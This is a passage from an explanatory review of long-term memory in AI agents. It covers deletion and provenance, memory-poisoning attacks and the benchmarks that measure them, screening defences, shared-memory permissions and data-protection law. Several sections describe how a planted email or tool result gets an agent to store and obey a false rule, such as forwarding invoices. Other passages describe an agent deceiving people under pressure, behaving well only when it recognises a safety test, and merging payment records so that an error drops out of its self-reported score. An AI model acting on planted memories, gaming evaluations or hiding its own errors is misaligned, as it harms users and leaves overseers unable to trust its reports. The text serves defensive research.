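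Some systems could repair derived memories instead. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) first withdraws everything that depends on a deleted or outdated record, then makes corrected versions available once they pass a check. Such methods need complete provenance, meaning a full trace of which records each memory came from. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) shows that deleting an original record leaves an earlier summary untouched, and that following provenance removes the summary too. However, it treats the complete provenance it uses as an ideal case. *Always-On Agents* warns that a system that condenses many records into a short summary may already have lost their provenance.

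An agent may be able to infer a deleted fact even after every copy is gone. Suppose Maya deletes the name of her employer but leaves one record saying that Tom is her manager and another saying that Tom runs sales at Acme. *MemCut* (2026) found that facts implied by such chains of relationships had the highest rate of recovery after deletion in 12 of the 16 configurations it compared. A similarity search may miss the remaining records because they often share few words with the deletion request.

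A skill can also preserve the effect of a fact without containing it. An assistant that knew about Maya's weekly hospital appointment might have learned never to book meetings on Tuesday mornings. If she deletes the appointment from the assistant's memory, the scheduling rule remains and could still hint at it. She can at least read the rule and decide whether to keep it. Ai considers it an open question what a deletion guarantee means in such cases, but argues that deletion must still mean something after the information has become part of a skill or the model's weights.

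Information in a model's weights is harder to delete because there is no entry to remove. *Machine unlearning* is an attempt to reduce the influence of particular training data by changing the weights again, but a stored memory can undo the result. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), a model's score on the information it was supposed to forget fell to 16.8 per cent after one unlearning method was used, then rose to 30.1 per cent when the researchers gave the agent its stored memory. The size of the increase varied, and the average for Llama-3.1-8B was slight. A company that trains a model on its users' memories would have to remove the information from both the weights and the store.

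## When someone else writes to the memory: poisoning tests and incidents

*Memory poisoning* means placing false or malicious records in an agent's memory to influence its later behaviour. Maya could name the facts she wanted her assistant to forget, but a user may not know that an outsider has planted a record.

An agent reads emails, web pages and documents as it works, and it may store information from them as if it came from the user. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference could keep leaking invoices long after the email has left its context.

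The email is a case of *prompt injection*, in which an agent treats outside text as an instruction. Ordinary prompt injection works only while that text is in the context, but a poisoned record can keep working after being stored once.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents save such text. The user's request and the email reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model can't reliably tell which parts came from whom. Its instructions for saving memories are often vague, such as to keep anything important, and usually nothing checks what the model decides to save before it is written to memory.

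An agent may write to its memory when it obeys an explicit request to remember something, follows a standing instruction to save useful information, summarises a long session, or turns a finished task into a skill. Outsiders and the user can both add to memory by these routes, so closing them to block outsiders would also stop the agent from learning from its user.

Such attacks have also affected commercial products. A persistent injection into ChatGPT's memory became public in 2024. Dash, Ge and colleagues cite 2025 reports by Rehberger on Google's Gemini and by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 on Amazon Bedrock. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported on "AI Recommendation Poisoning", in which web links are used to plant recommendations in assistants' memories for profit. Users may never notice, because the assistant's advice still looks ordinary.

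### From an outside text to a changed action

A poisoning attack succeeds only if the agent stores the malicious record, retrieves it for a later task, and acts on it. Dash, Ge and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks, and used it to test two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B.

OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34.25 per cent of cases and Hermes in 66.67 per cent. Once stored, the content influenced a later session in 17.40 per cent of cases on OpenClaw and 64.70 per cent on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes.

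Hermes saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to call a search tool to retrieve memories. Loading a memory file in full prevents a search from missing the user's rules, but it also ensures that any planted rule is loaded.

These rates may differ in real use. Both agents ran on the same model, and in the email, web and Slack cases the researchers supplied the outside text directly, labelled as untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it.

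Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. They put one malicious text into the result of a tool call during the first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table shows the results for their basic attacks across 93 task sequences.

| Memory system | Sequences where it stored the planted content (%) | Later tasks where it retrieved that content (%) | Sequences where the agent acted on it in a later task (%) |
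|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92 | 89.84 | 45.70 |
| Memora | 97.85 | 86.18 | 38.71 |
| Graphiti | 98.39 | 33.43 | 24.73 |
| Letta | 98.92 | 64.88 | 16.67 |
| Mem0 | 60.75 | 56.70 | 14.52 |

Mem0 stored the least, possibly because it reduces each session to short facts and loses some of the attack along with other details. Graphiti stored almost everything, but its searches return separate facts about how things are related, and these often left out the planted instruction.

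The planted content also spread, because an agent that acts on a poisoned record may save an account of what it did, which becomes a second poisoned record. In 18 to 40 per cent of the cases where a system retrieved planted content, at least some of it came from these later records. As with EHRAgent's faulty aspirin code, deleting the first record leaves the others in place.

In another test, the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. These competed with the planted content, so every system retrieved it less often. The agent using Letta never acted on the planted content in a later task, but the agent using Memora still did so at least once in 45.16 per cent of sequences.

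### Screening memories in HEAMS

Goel and colleagues tested MilaMem against 360 attacks from MPBench, 60 of each of its six types. They wrote the planted records to memory themselves, so the test doesn't show how often an outsider could get an agent to store them.

A language model screened the records for unsafe content when they arrived, when the agent retrieved them, or both. The figures show how often the planted record did not influence the agent's answer.

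| What the attacker plants | No screening (%) | At storage (%) | At recall (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct instruction to remember something | 55.00 | 88.33 | 86.67 | 91.67 |
| An instruction that depends on a later reply | 25.00 | 93.33 | 91.67 | 96.67 |
| A claim meant to survive summarising | 36.67 | 83.33 | 81.67 | 90.00 |
| A plausible false fact | 55.00 | 96.67 | 93.33 | 98.33 |
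| A false record of past success | 38.33 | 80.00 | 75.00 | 86.67 |
| A harmful procedure stored as a skill | 30.00 | 68.33 | 65.00 | 68.33 |
| **All 360 attacks** | **40.00** | **85.00** | **82.22** | **88.61** |

Without screening, the agent followed 216 of the 360 planted records. With both screens, it followed 41, of which 19 were skills. The result for skills is hard to interpret because the test questions repeated the planted instruction, so the agent could have followed it without using its memory.

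The researchers developed the screening rules using examples from the benchmark, so the rules may work less well on unfamiliar attacks. The rules target security risks such as leaked passwords, disabled safeguards and data sent to outsiders, so a planted recommendation for a particular supplier would probably pass.

The test included no harmless records, so it can't show how many useful memories the screens would block. Other HEAMS tests, which used different rules, suggest that the loss could be noticeable. The filter that enforced users' retention policies also discarded many permitted facts. A recall filter for private information reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 57.61 to 31.82 per cent, but also reduced the share of helpful answers from 74.90 to 70.10 per cent.

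### Five requirements for a memory store

Besides screening a record's content, a system can control who may write it and track where it came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sets out five requirements. The last column applies them to the false rule about invoices.

| Requirement | Meaning | Applied to the invoice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorization | Every record has an authenticated source with permission to write it | The sender of the email can't write a rule for the user |
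| Provenance visibility | An auditor can trace a record to its origin, through any summaries | The user can find the email behind the rule |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only records that the person or agent asking may see | The rule does not reach agents outside its scope |
| Rollbackability | The system can restore an earlier state | The memory returns to its state before the email |
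| Verified forgetting | After a deletion, tests recover the information no more often than a set limit | Test questions check whether any copy of the rule remains |

The rollback requirement addresses the conflict between recovery and erasure that arose with MemTxn. In simplified form, it is

restored memory = P(earlier memory)

where P applies the current rules on deletion and access. If Maya erased her address on Tuesday and the system restores Monday's memory on Wednesday, her address must stay erased.

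An empty memory would be very secure, so Lin and colleagues also test whether the memory is useful. The agent has to reach a minimum score on tasks that need memory, and the evaluator must set that minimum above what the agent scores with its memory switched off.

Write authorization fails if a record loses its source on the way into memory. For example, if the agent summarises the email and saves the summary under its own name, the false rule looks like the agent's own conclusion. TMA-NM, one of the designs in the survey, prevents this by tying a record's authority to its authenticated origin, so a summary of an outsider's email has no more authority than the email. This works only if the software labels the origin correctly.

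Summaries can also distort a user's own words. In one experiment the survey describes, agents sometimes recorded a user's claim in their notes with more certainty than the user had expressed. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less in a later session. Someone reviewing a memory should therefore be able to see the original message beside the stored version.

*Confirmation* asks the user to approve a memory or value before it can do damage. VerificAgent and MemoSync have people check proposed memories before the agent can use them. PerMIT asks the user to confirm an exact value for use with a particular tool, such as the address that will receive her invoices. This is more informative than a general request for permission because she sees the value itself.

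Rollback is for attacks that nobody caught in time. It can't take back an invoice the agent has already sent, and restoring the whole memory also discards good records saved since the attack. Selective repair avoids that loss but requires finding everything based on the bad record. In a study of agents that learn new skills from old ones, removing only the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing all the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

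### Several users with changing permissions

In a company, several people and agents may write to the same store, and their permissions change as they join or leave projects. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a memory for this situation in *Collaborative Memory*, with a private store for each user and a shared store for records that can help other people.

Every record includes details of its origin that nobody can change: when it was created, which user contributed it, which agents helped produce it, and which resources they used, such as databases or documents. A write policy determines what to keep and whether to share it, and can remove names or sensitive details first. A separate read policy can limit what an agent sees for a particular request.

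The system also keeps two lists of permissions, one of the agents each user may call and one of the resources each agent may use. When agent *a* works for user *u* at time *t*, it can read a shared record *m* only if

agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t) and resources(m) ⊆ resources(a, t)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The user must therefore have access to every agent that helped create the record, and the agent must have access to every resource used to create it.

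In an invented example, a finance agent uses the payroll database to write a shared note about overtime. A user, Tom, is allowed to call both the finance agent and a planning agent, but the planning agent can't use the payroll database, so it won't see the note if he asks it about overtime. If an administrator gives the planning agent access to payroll in June and withdraws it in July, the agent can read the note only in June. Nobody has to edit or delete the note, because the system checks current permissions each time.

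Scoped retrieval can stop one user's records from reaching another. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users in which a pooled search returned other users' entries. Separating the stores, filtering the search by owner, or checking each result's owner could each block the leak.

The rule does not establish whether a record is true. If an agent takes a false claim from a supplier's website and puts it in the shared store, everyone with the right permissions can receive it. Sharing makes a successful attack more damaging, so a shared store needs stricter write rules than a private one. To repair the damage, an administrator could use the recorded origins to find every record that drew on the same website.

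### When the user's own settings cause harm

Write authorization does not protect against mistakes by people who are allowed to write. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) investigated whether ordinary-looking settings could lead an agent to do harm with no attacker involved. The agent was modelled on OpenClaw, whose behaviour depends on editable files that describe its personality, user, long-term memory and scheduled tasks.

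The researchers took the 473 most downloaded skills from a public collection and had a model devise 1,590 harmful actions that the skills might make possible, such as turning a speaker up to an unsafe volume. For each action, a search program changed the agent's files and instructions, ran the agent with simulated tools and kept developing the most promising versions. They instructed the program to keep the changes realistic and not to ask for the harmful action or use manipulation.

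It found settings that produced 39.2 per cent of the actions and at least one harmful action for 75.1 per cent of the skills. A separate language model rated 91.8 per cent of the successful settings as benign. Changing a single file was enough for 8.3 per cent of the actions, but most successes required changes to two or three files.

The agent sometimes interpreted vague instructions in the most extreme way, for example by deleting large numbers of files or messages without checking with the user. Scheduled tasks were especially risky because the agent tended not to interrupt the user for confirmation. Of the successful settings, 68.7 per cent included a change to the scheduled-tasks file, so the study is only partly about memory.

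It also doesn't show how often users create such settings. The program could try 125 versions in each search and stopped at the first success, whereas a person usually writes one version and doesn't aim for harm. Nöther and colleagues conclude that a misconfigured agent is a substantially greater risk than one under attack, because on a smaller set of actions their search produced 38.2 per cent and prompt injection only 7.8 per cent. That comparison is weak because they don't describe a similar search for effective injections.

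The study shows that reading each edit separately is not enough. An instruction to keep a workspace tidy and an instruction to clean it up weekly are each harmless, but together they may lead an agent to delete messages that somebody needs. A conflict check like Semantic Commit's might miss this combination because the two instructions agree with each other. A trial run with simulated tools would be more likely to expose it. Designers could also separate permission to edit preferences from permission to remove safeguards, so that no stored preference can switch off the confirmation before a mass deletion.

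### Can a person spot a plausible false record?

None of these studies tested human reviewers. The closest evidence comes from Dash, Ge and colleagues, who ran four automatic detectors on the attack texts. The best detector, PromptArmor, caught 84.44 per cent of attacks that contained recognisable signs such as explicit commands, but only 42.50 per cent of those written to look like ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't improve the result.

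In HEAMS, by contrast, plausible false facts were the easiest type to block. The two tests used different detectors and measures, and the HEAMS screens had rules written with examples from the benchmark. Those rules describe what a record would make an agent do, such as skip a security check, so they can catch a dangerous instruction even when its wording seems innocent. They are less useful against a false delivery date or price, which looks exactly like a true one.

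One advantage a person has over a detector is that she may know the facts. If a record says she wants her invoices forwarded, she can recognise that she never asked for this. A record that gives a supplier's new bank details is harder for her to judge. It may be true, and she can't tell from the wording, so she would have to call the supplier on a number she already has.

She also has to notice the record among many others. PromptArmor caught 67.67 per cent of all attacks and wrongly flagged 1.00 per cent of harmless texts. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 texts an office processes are attacks. The detector would miss about 32 attacks, which the reviewer would never see. It would flag the other 68 along with 999 harmless texts, so only about one warning in 16 would be real. A reviewer who gets used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss the real warnings too.

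The MemoSync interviews and the Semantic Commit study give little reason to expect that reviewers will read everything else carefully. Reviewers should probably focus on records that could cause serious harm, such as those that affect payments, access, deletions or where information is sent. The display should also state each record's source. A reviewer may well approve "You prefer to forward invoices", but would have a reason to refuse if the display said "An email from an unknown sender says that you prefer to forward invoices".

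## Proposals to give users, and not agents, control of memory

The false rule about invoices does lasting damage because the agent can save the contents of an email to its own memory. In January 2025, DeChant proposed four principles for agents' memory, one of which would stop agents from editing their records. His paper is about episodic memory and presents arguments but no new experiments.

### Why an agent's record of its own past matters

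DeChant starts from research on human memory. People with damage to the brain regions involved in memory also describe imagined future scenes with little detail or coherence. Some psychologists think that people plan by recombining pieces of past events. An agent that could do this might plan better, but it might also reuse events it had misunderstood. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner go to a neighbour's flat to borrow sugar. When the owner later asks it to bake cookies, the robot tries to get sugar from the same flat, without understanding that it needs the neighbour's permission to go in.

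Memory could also help an agent deceive people. An agent can deny a bad action without remembering anything, but to keep up a deception for weeks it must remember what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to commit an illegal act in a simulation. The model deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad. This is weak evidence about stored memory, because the model used the scratchpad to reason about its current task, and the extra reasoning may have caused the increase.

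His third concern is *situational awareness*, an agent's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. An agent that remembered past safety tests might learn when they take place or what they contain, and behave well only during tests.

The same records can make an agent safer. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, but people can check its records afterwards. They also need an accurate history of the agent's actions to explain them. DeChant suggests that a government could inspect the memory of an agent with both civil and military uses to verify that its buyer uses it peacefully. People could also choose which episodes an agent may draw on when it plans.

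DeChant claims that an agent's own history is the easiest information to keep from it. Developers can't yet reliably remove facts from a model's weights, and an agent with internet access can look up public facts and techniques that developers left out of its training. Its past actions aren't public, so people can withhold them if the only records are in a store that people control. For example, an operator could delete every record of a safety test so that the agent couldn't learn the testing schedule.

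The claim is weakest in assuming that the history exists only in that store. A coding agent leaves dated changes in a project's version history, and an office agent leaves sent emails and calendar entries. Either could reconstruct much of its past from these records, which it often needs for its work. The claim is most convincing for agents that leave few records, or whose operators also restrict what the agents can read.

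### The four principles

1. Users can interpret the memories.
2. Users can add and delete memories.
3. Users can isolate the memories and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. The agent can't edit its memories.

**Interpretation.** A user can read text or watch a video directly. For compressed memories, DeChant would accept having the system summarise an episode or answer questions such as "what was different this time?" This works only if the answers are complete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found that the memory the products displayed, together with their answers to general questions about it, left out an average of 20 per cent of what they had stored. Users who don't know that a memory exists can't ask for it to be deleted.

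DeChant wants users to be able to insert episodes the agent never experienced. Some would be examples to imitate, like the demonstrations in AgentRR and ICAL. Others would be warnings that could help the agent recognise when it was starting to repeat a bad action.

Warnings are the riskier of the two, because experience-following might make a mistake more likely when the agent's memory describes it in detail. DeChant lists the use of bad examples as an open research question. Until someone tests it, storing a short rule with its reason is probably safer than storing the whole episode. One such rule is "Don't pay an account that appears only in an email, because the email may be false".

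He also suggests giving every agent in a group the same memories to make their behaviour more predictable, or keeping one agent's memories separate to stop dangerous information from spreading.

**Detachment.** A store of text records outside the model already meets this principle, and DeChant thinks a searchable store of this kind is the simplest design. He accepts that it may leave agents without some abilities, since human memories involve many parts of the brain at once.

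*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) reports an experiment with memory that is harder to detach, the keys and values that a model computes from earlier text and uses as it writes. Ramesh tracked which of these numbers came from each exchange in a conversation. To delete an exchange, the software excluded its numbers and recalculated the filter that selects what the model can use. With a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the method passed its checks for recall and deletion on six of eight records. The model also revealed fewer deleted answers than when Ramesh only told it to forget.

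But an attacker could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the record. The numbers stored for later parts of a conversation can contain information from earlier parts, so deleting the numbers for one exchange doesn't remove its influence on the rest. Similarly, when agents write summaries, the text can retain information from an exchange that has since been deleted.

### Should an agent edit its own memory?

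The fourth principle is the furthest from current practice. Mem0, Letta and ChatGPT all let a model revise their memories.

There are good practical reasons for this. Facts go out of date, duplicates accumulate, and people rarely maintain the memory themselves. The agents that Xiong and colleagues tested also did badly when they kept every record.

But an agent can have a useful memory without rewriting the original text. Goel and colleagues tested their five memory systems on BEAM, a benchmark with very long conversation histories, and on STALE, which tests whether an agent recognises that a fact no longer holds.

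| Memory system | What happens to the stored text | BEAM, histories of a million tokens (%) | STALE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | Stays as written, and the newest entries enter the context | 29.86 | 69.83 |
| Mem0 | A model condenses it into facts, which it updates or removes | 44.86 | 48.33 |
| Letta | An internal agent edits the core memory | 45.86 | 36.42 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Stays as written, with an index of people and things | 59.71 | 56.50 |
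| MilaMem | Stays as written, and a model marks entries that newer ones replace | 57.29 | 56.17 |

HippoRAG 2 and MilaMem, which keep the original wording, beat Mem0 and Letta on both tests. The in-context system did best on STALE, but it used about 238,000 tokens per question and failed on histories too long for its context. These results come from one run of each system, and the systems differ in how they search, so keeping the original wording may not be the cause of the higher scores. But the results do show that a system can recall facts well without rewriting them, even when the facts change.

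MilaMem's method suggests a compromise in which a model can label a record as outdated, which changes what the agent retrieves, but the text stays intact for a person to check. A wrong label is easier to reverse than a wrong rewrite, which may destroy the only correct version. *MemMachine* (2026) similarly treats the raw record of each conversation as the "ground truth" for accuracy and audits. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents often drop dates and links to sources when they condense logs into general rules.

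DeChant's reason for the fourth principle is the risk of *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task better. If the score depends on what the agent reports from memory, changing the memory may be easier than changing its behaviour.

Suppose Priya works in a company's accounts department, and her agent pays suppliers. On 3 June it sends £1,400 meant for Daniel, a freelance designer, to a false bank account it found in an email. On 10 June it sends the money again, this time to Daniel's account. It later merges the two records into one: "Paid Daniel £1,400 for design work in June." The company judges the agent by the share of payments that needed correcting, which the agent calculates from its memory, so the merged record leaves the error out of the count.

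The agent doesn't have to intend this. A routine that merges similar records to save space would have the same effect. If the company also trained the agent on the score, training could favour merging records in ways that hide errors. DeChant presents this as a possibility and cites no case of it.

A ban on later edits would stop the merger, but it wouldn't ensure that the first record was true. DeChant accepts that something has to shape a memory when the system creates it, and an agent that writes its own account of 3 June can leave out the error from the start. The company would do better to calculate the score from the bank's statements, or from a log that the surrounding software writes whenever the agent uses a tool. The agent could then tidy its working notes without changing the evidence of its errors.

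### Deletion and evidence

DeChant's second principle also conflicts with the use of memory for oversight. Suppose Priya told the agent to skip the usual phone call to confirm new bank details, then deleted the episode after the fraud. The deletion may be good for the agent, which can no longer imitate the skipped check, but it prevents the auditor from finding out who gave the instruction. In DeChant's example of government inspection, a buyer who had misused the agent could likewise delete the evidence.

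He recognises that recording an agent's actions helps people control it but also threatens their privacy, and leaves the balance to wider discussion. He gives "users" complete control over memory, but in a company that word could mean Priya, her manager or the firm. Daniel isn't a user, although the record contains his name and address.

One answer is to keep two stores. Users can edit the memory that the agent consults, while a separate *append-only log*, to which software can add entries but from which nobody can remove them, preserves what happened. Such logs commonly use a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. If eᵢ is entry i and H is the hash function, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

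hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone alters entry 3, its fingerprint and every later one change. An auditor who holds a copy of the latest fingerprint will notice. Without an outside copy, someone could cut off the last few entries and leave a shorter log that still looks valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes such a log for agents, notes the same weakness, and calls for copies on another machine.

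However, if Daniel asks the company to remove his address, deleting it from the agent's memory still leaves it in a complete log. Cryptographic erasure partly solves this by destroying the key needed to decrypt the log entry. If the software computes each fingerprint from the encrypted text, the fingerprints still match afterwards, so an auditor can confirm that nobody removed or replaced the entry.

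In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software derives each event's key from a master key that covers a longer period. Destroying only the event's key doesn't make the event permanently unreadable, because anyone with the master key can derive the event's key again. Destroying the master key also makes the period's other entries unreadable, unless the operator has first protected their keys in another way.

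*Forget the Lineage* uses cryptographic erasure on memories and their backups. It counts everything in the model's context as a source of what the model writes, and it advises designers to keep that context small to limit how much one deletion removes.

For the payment to Daniel, the choices look like this:

| Choice | Can the agent use the episode? | What can an auditor learn? | Do Daniel's details remain? |
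|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the memory and keep no log | No | Nothing | No |
| Hide the memory and keep a full log | No | Everything | Yes |
| Erase the memory and destroy the log entry's key | No | That an entry existed | Only in unreadable form |
| Erase the memory and keep a short log | No | The date, the amount and the skipped check | Only if someone can link the entry to him |

A short log with an expiry date seems the best default for actions with consequences, such as payments. The company should decide what the log contains before anything goes wrong, because afterwards the people asking for deletion may be those with the most to hide. Private conversations need less logging. If a user tells an assistant about an illness, no auditor has a claim to that record, and the user should be able to erase it completely.

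### An independent custodian

Goel and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that the memory system should be the custodian of the user's information and separate from the agents that use it.

- The information outlives any one agent. A duty to honour a deletion continues after the agent that wrote the record has stopped running.
- Several agents may share one memory, including some that the user didn't build and can't inspect. If each agent were responsible for protecting the information, it would be only as safe as the least careful one allowed.
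- An agent with a task to finish will use whatever helps, and the text it reads can manipulate it. It is badly placed to decide what it should see.

Every request for a memory passes through the memory system, which can treat each agent as untrusted. The user sets policies on what the system may store and reveal, and these override its default rules.

The HEAMS privacy tests support the third reason. Agents wrote messages using memories that contained both suitable and unsuitable details for the recipient. With HippoRAG 2, the best system on BEAM, the agent wrote helpful messages in 94.79 per cent of tasks but leaked something private in 71.74 per cent. MilaMem's recall filter raised the share of messages that were both helpful and free of leaks from 30.86 to 45.95 per cent, but more than half of the messages still failed.

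The proposal moves the power to edit memory from the agent to the custodian. MilaMem's own language model decides which records are outdated and which match a deletion request, so the custodian can make the same kinds of mistake as an agent. An attacker can also write text to mislead the screening model. Separating the custodian from the agent still helps because the custodian has no task that it could finish sooner by revealing too much. HEAMS doesn't yet test an important part of the proposal, which is whether a system asks for the user's approval when her policy requires it.

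If the company that sells the agent also runs the memory system that acts as custodian, the user still depends on that company's interests. Developers can use the Agent Memory System Card, a standard form published by Goel and colleagues, to state details that can't be learned from behavioural tests: who hosts the data, who governs it and whether users can move it elsewhere.

### Requiring an editable memory by law

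In December 2025, Feng, Kim and colleagues proposed in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that governments regulate what agents show their users. They examined 22 publicly available agents and identified six features that a law could require. One is a memory that is easy to find and that users can inspect, add to, change and delete from. The others include a button to interrupt the agent and a visible record of its plans and actions.

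Governments already regulate interfaces in this way. Several countries require marketing emails to include a one-click way to unsubscribe. A rule about the interface also forces changes to the underlying system, because a delete button works only if the system can delete what it has stored.

Many products already have memory pages because customers like them. Feng, Kim and colleagues want a legal requirement anyway, so that developers can't remove the controls for convenience or under commercial pressure. Controls can change after people have come to rely on them, whatever the reason. OpenAI, for example, replaced its list of saved memories with a summary. The researchers also worry that developers will bury the page deep in a settings menu, and suggest a rule on the number of clicks needed to reach it. They write "a minimum number", but presumably mean a maximum. The worry seems justified,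 since most people in FENCE's trial never found the ordinary assistant's memory page.

The researchers advise regulators to start with features that developers have little reason to offer, such as a display showing whether the agent's isolated workspace is still secure, so memory might not come first. They also recommend testing interface rules on real users, in case the rules backfire, and having safety institutes or independent evaluators check that each feature works as it should.

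That check is essential, because a company could comply with a rule about screens by providing a page that does little. Most deletion requests failed in the HEAMS tests. *FORGETMENOT* also found that commercial agents sometimes revealed deleted information, and it proposes a stricter requirement. Providers would have to disclose all the information about a user that could influence the agent's later behaviour, and the agent would have to be unable to retrieve deleted information or use it in answers and tool calls. An evaluator could test this without knowing how the company stores its data.

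### What data protection law gives people

The EU's GDPR already gives people some control. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay. Article 17 gives them a right to have personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when an organisation no longer needs it, or when they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping it. *The Right to Be Remembered* (2025) points out that this right can apply even to accurate data. The paper objects that AI needs a complete and truthful record of history, but that is a weak argument for keeping a private agent's note of someone's address.

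These rights are narrower than DeChant's second principle. They belong to the person the data describes, who may not be the agent's user. Daniel can ask Priya's company to correct his bank details even though he has never used its agent. The rights require the organisation to act, but don't entitle people to edit the store themselves or add a demonstration to it. Article 17 also has exceptions, including for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The company could therefore refuse to erase the payment from its accounts, though this wouldn't justify leaving Daniel's address in the agent's memory.

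Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) has given the most detailed advice on agents' memory. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) states that if an agent's memory holds personal data, it must be designed from the start to let people access, correct and erase that data and object to its processing. It advises organisations to separate memory by purpose, case and user, set strict retention periods, and let users switch off lasting storage where appropriate. It distinguishes this from prompting the agent to ignore what it has stored.

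The AEPD calls activity logs a "shadow memory". They make an agent's actions traceable, but they can amount to excessive surveillance of employees. A model that serves several parts of an organisation may also collect personal data from all of them. The AEPD suggests that the model's log hold only the origin and type of each request, and that each part of the organisation record the content under its own rules.

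According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation under the GDPR in 2022 for storing too much information about erasure requests in its logs. The paper advises keeping erased data out of logs and giving old logs an expiry date. Whether destroying a key counts as erasure is unsettled. *Agent Flight Recorder* presents it as a practical measure and says its legal effect depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data still point to a person. Pressure to keep logs will grow because Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

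Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) discussed agents in a January 2026 report that isn't formal guidance. *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that one false entry in an agent's memory may affect many decisions. In its example, a lettings company's agent judges a prospective tenant on incorrect information. If the agent has gathered data from many sources and drawn its own inferences, the company may struggle to find the original error and everything that followed from it. The ICO also suggests that organisations may need a separate system to monitor an agent's logs. In October, Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quoted the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

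Other authorities are at an earlier stage. France's data protection authority published a joint note with the country's AI and Digital Council in July 2026. Unless, a company that sells agents, writes in *What your agent remembers, and for how long* (2026) that the note lists persistent memory among four areas of risk but sets no firm requirements. The Council of Europe drafted guidelines covering chatbot memory and agents. Rijo reported in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026) that the guidelines were due for adoption in November. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) that it had been in talks with several global technology companies. The regulator leads EU supervision of those companies, so its decisions could affect people in every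 member state.

*Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works, of which 112 dealt with recovery or removal, but almost all of these concerned information in a model's weights. Few addressed how to delete a memory and everything an agent had derived from it, which a request under Article 17 may require.

Many of an agent's records fall outside these rights because they aren't personal data. The AEPD's guidance excludes agents that process no personal data, such as a system that looks for anomalies in stock market prices. A detail such as the name of the employee who gave an instruction can make a record personal. But if a laboratory's agent stores the wrong way to calibrate a machine, and the record identifies nobody, a technician has no right under Article 16 to have it corrected. The rule that Feng, Kim and colleagues propose could cover that record, because it would apply to the agent's memory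 whether or not the contents were personal.
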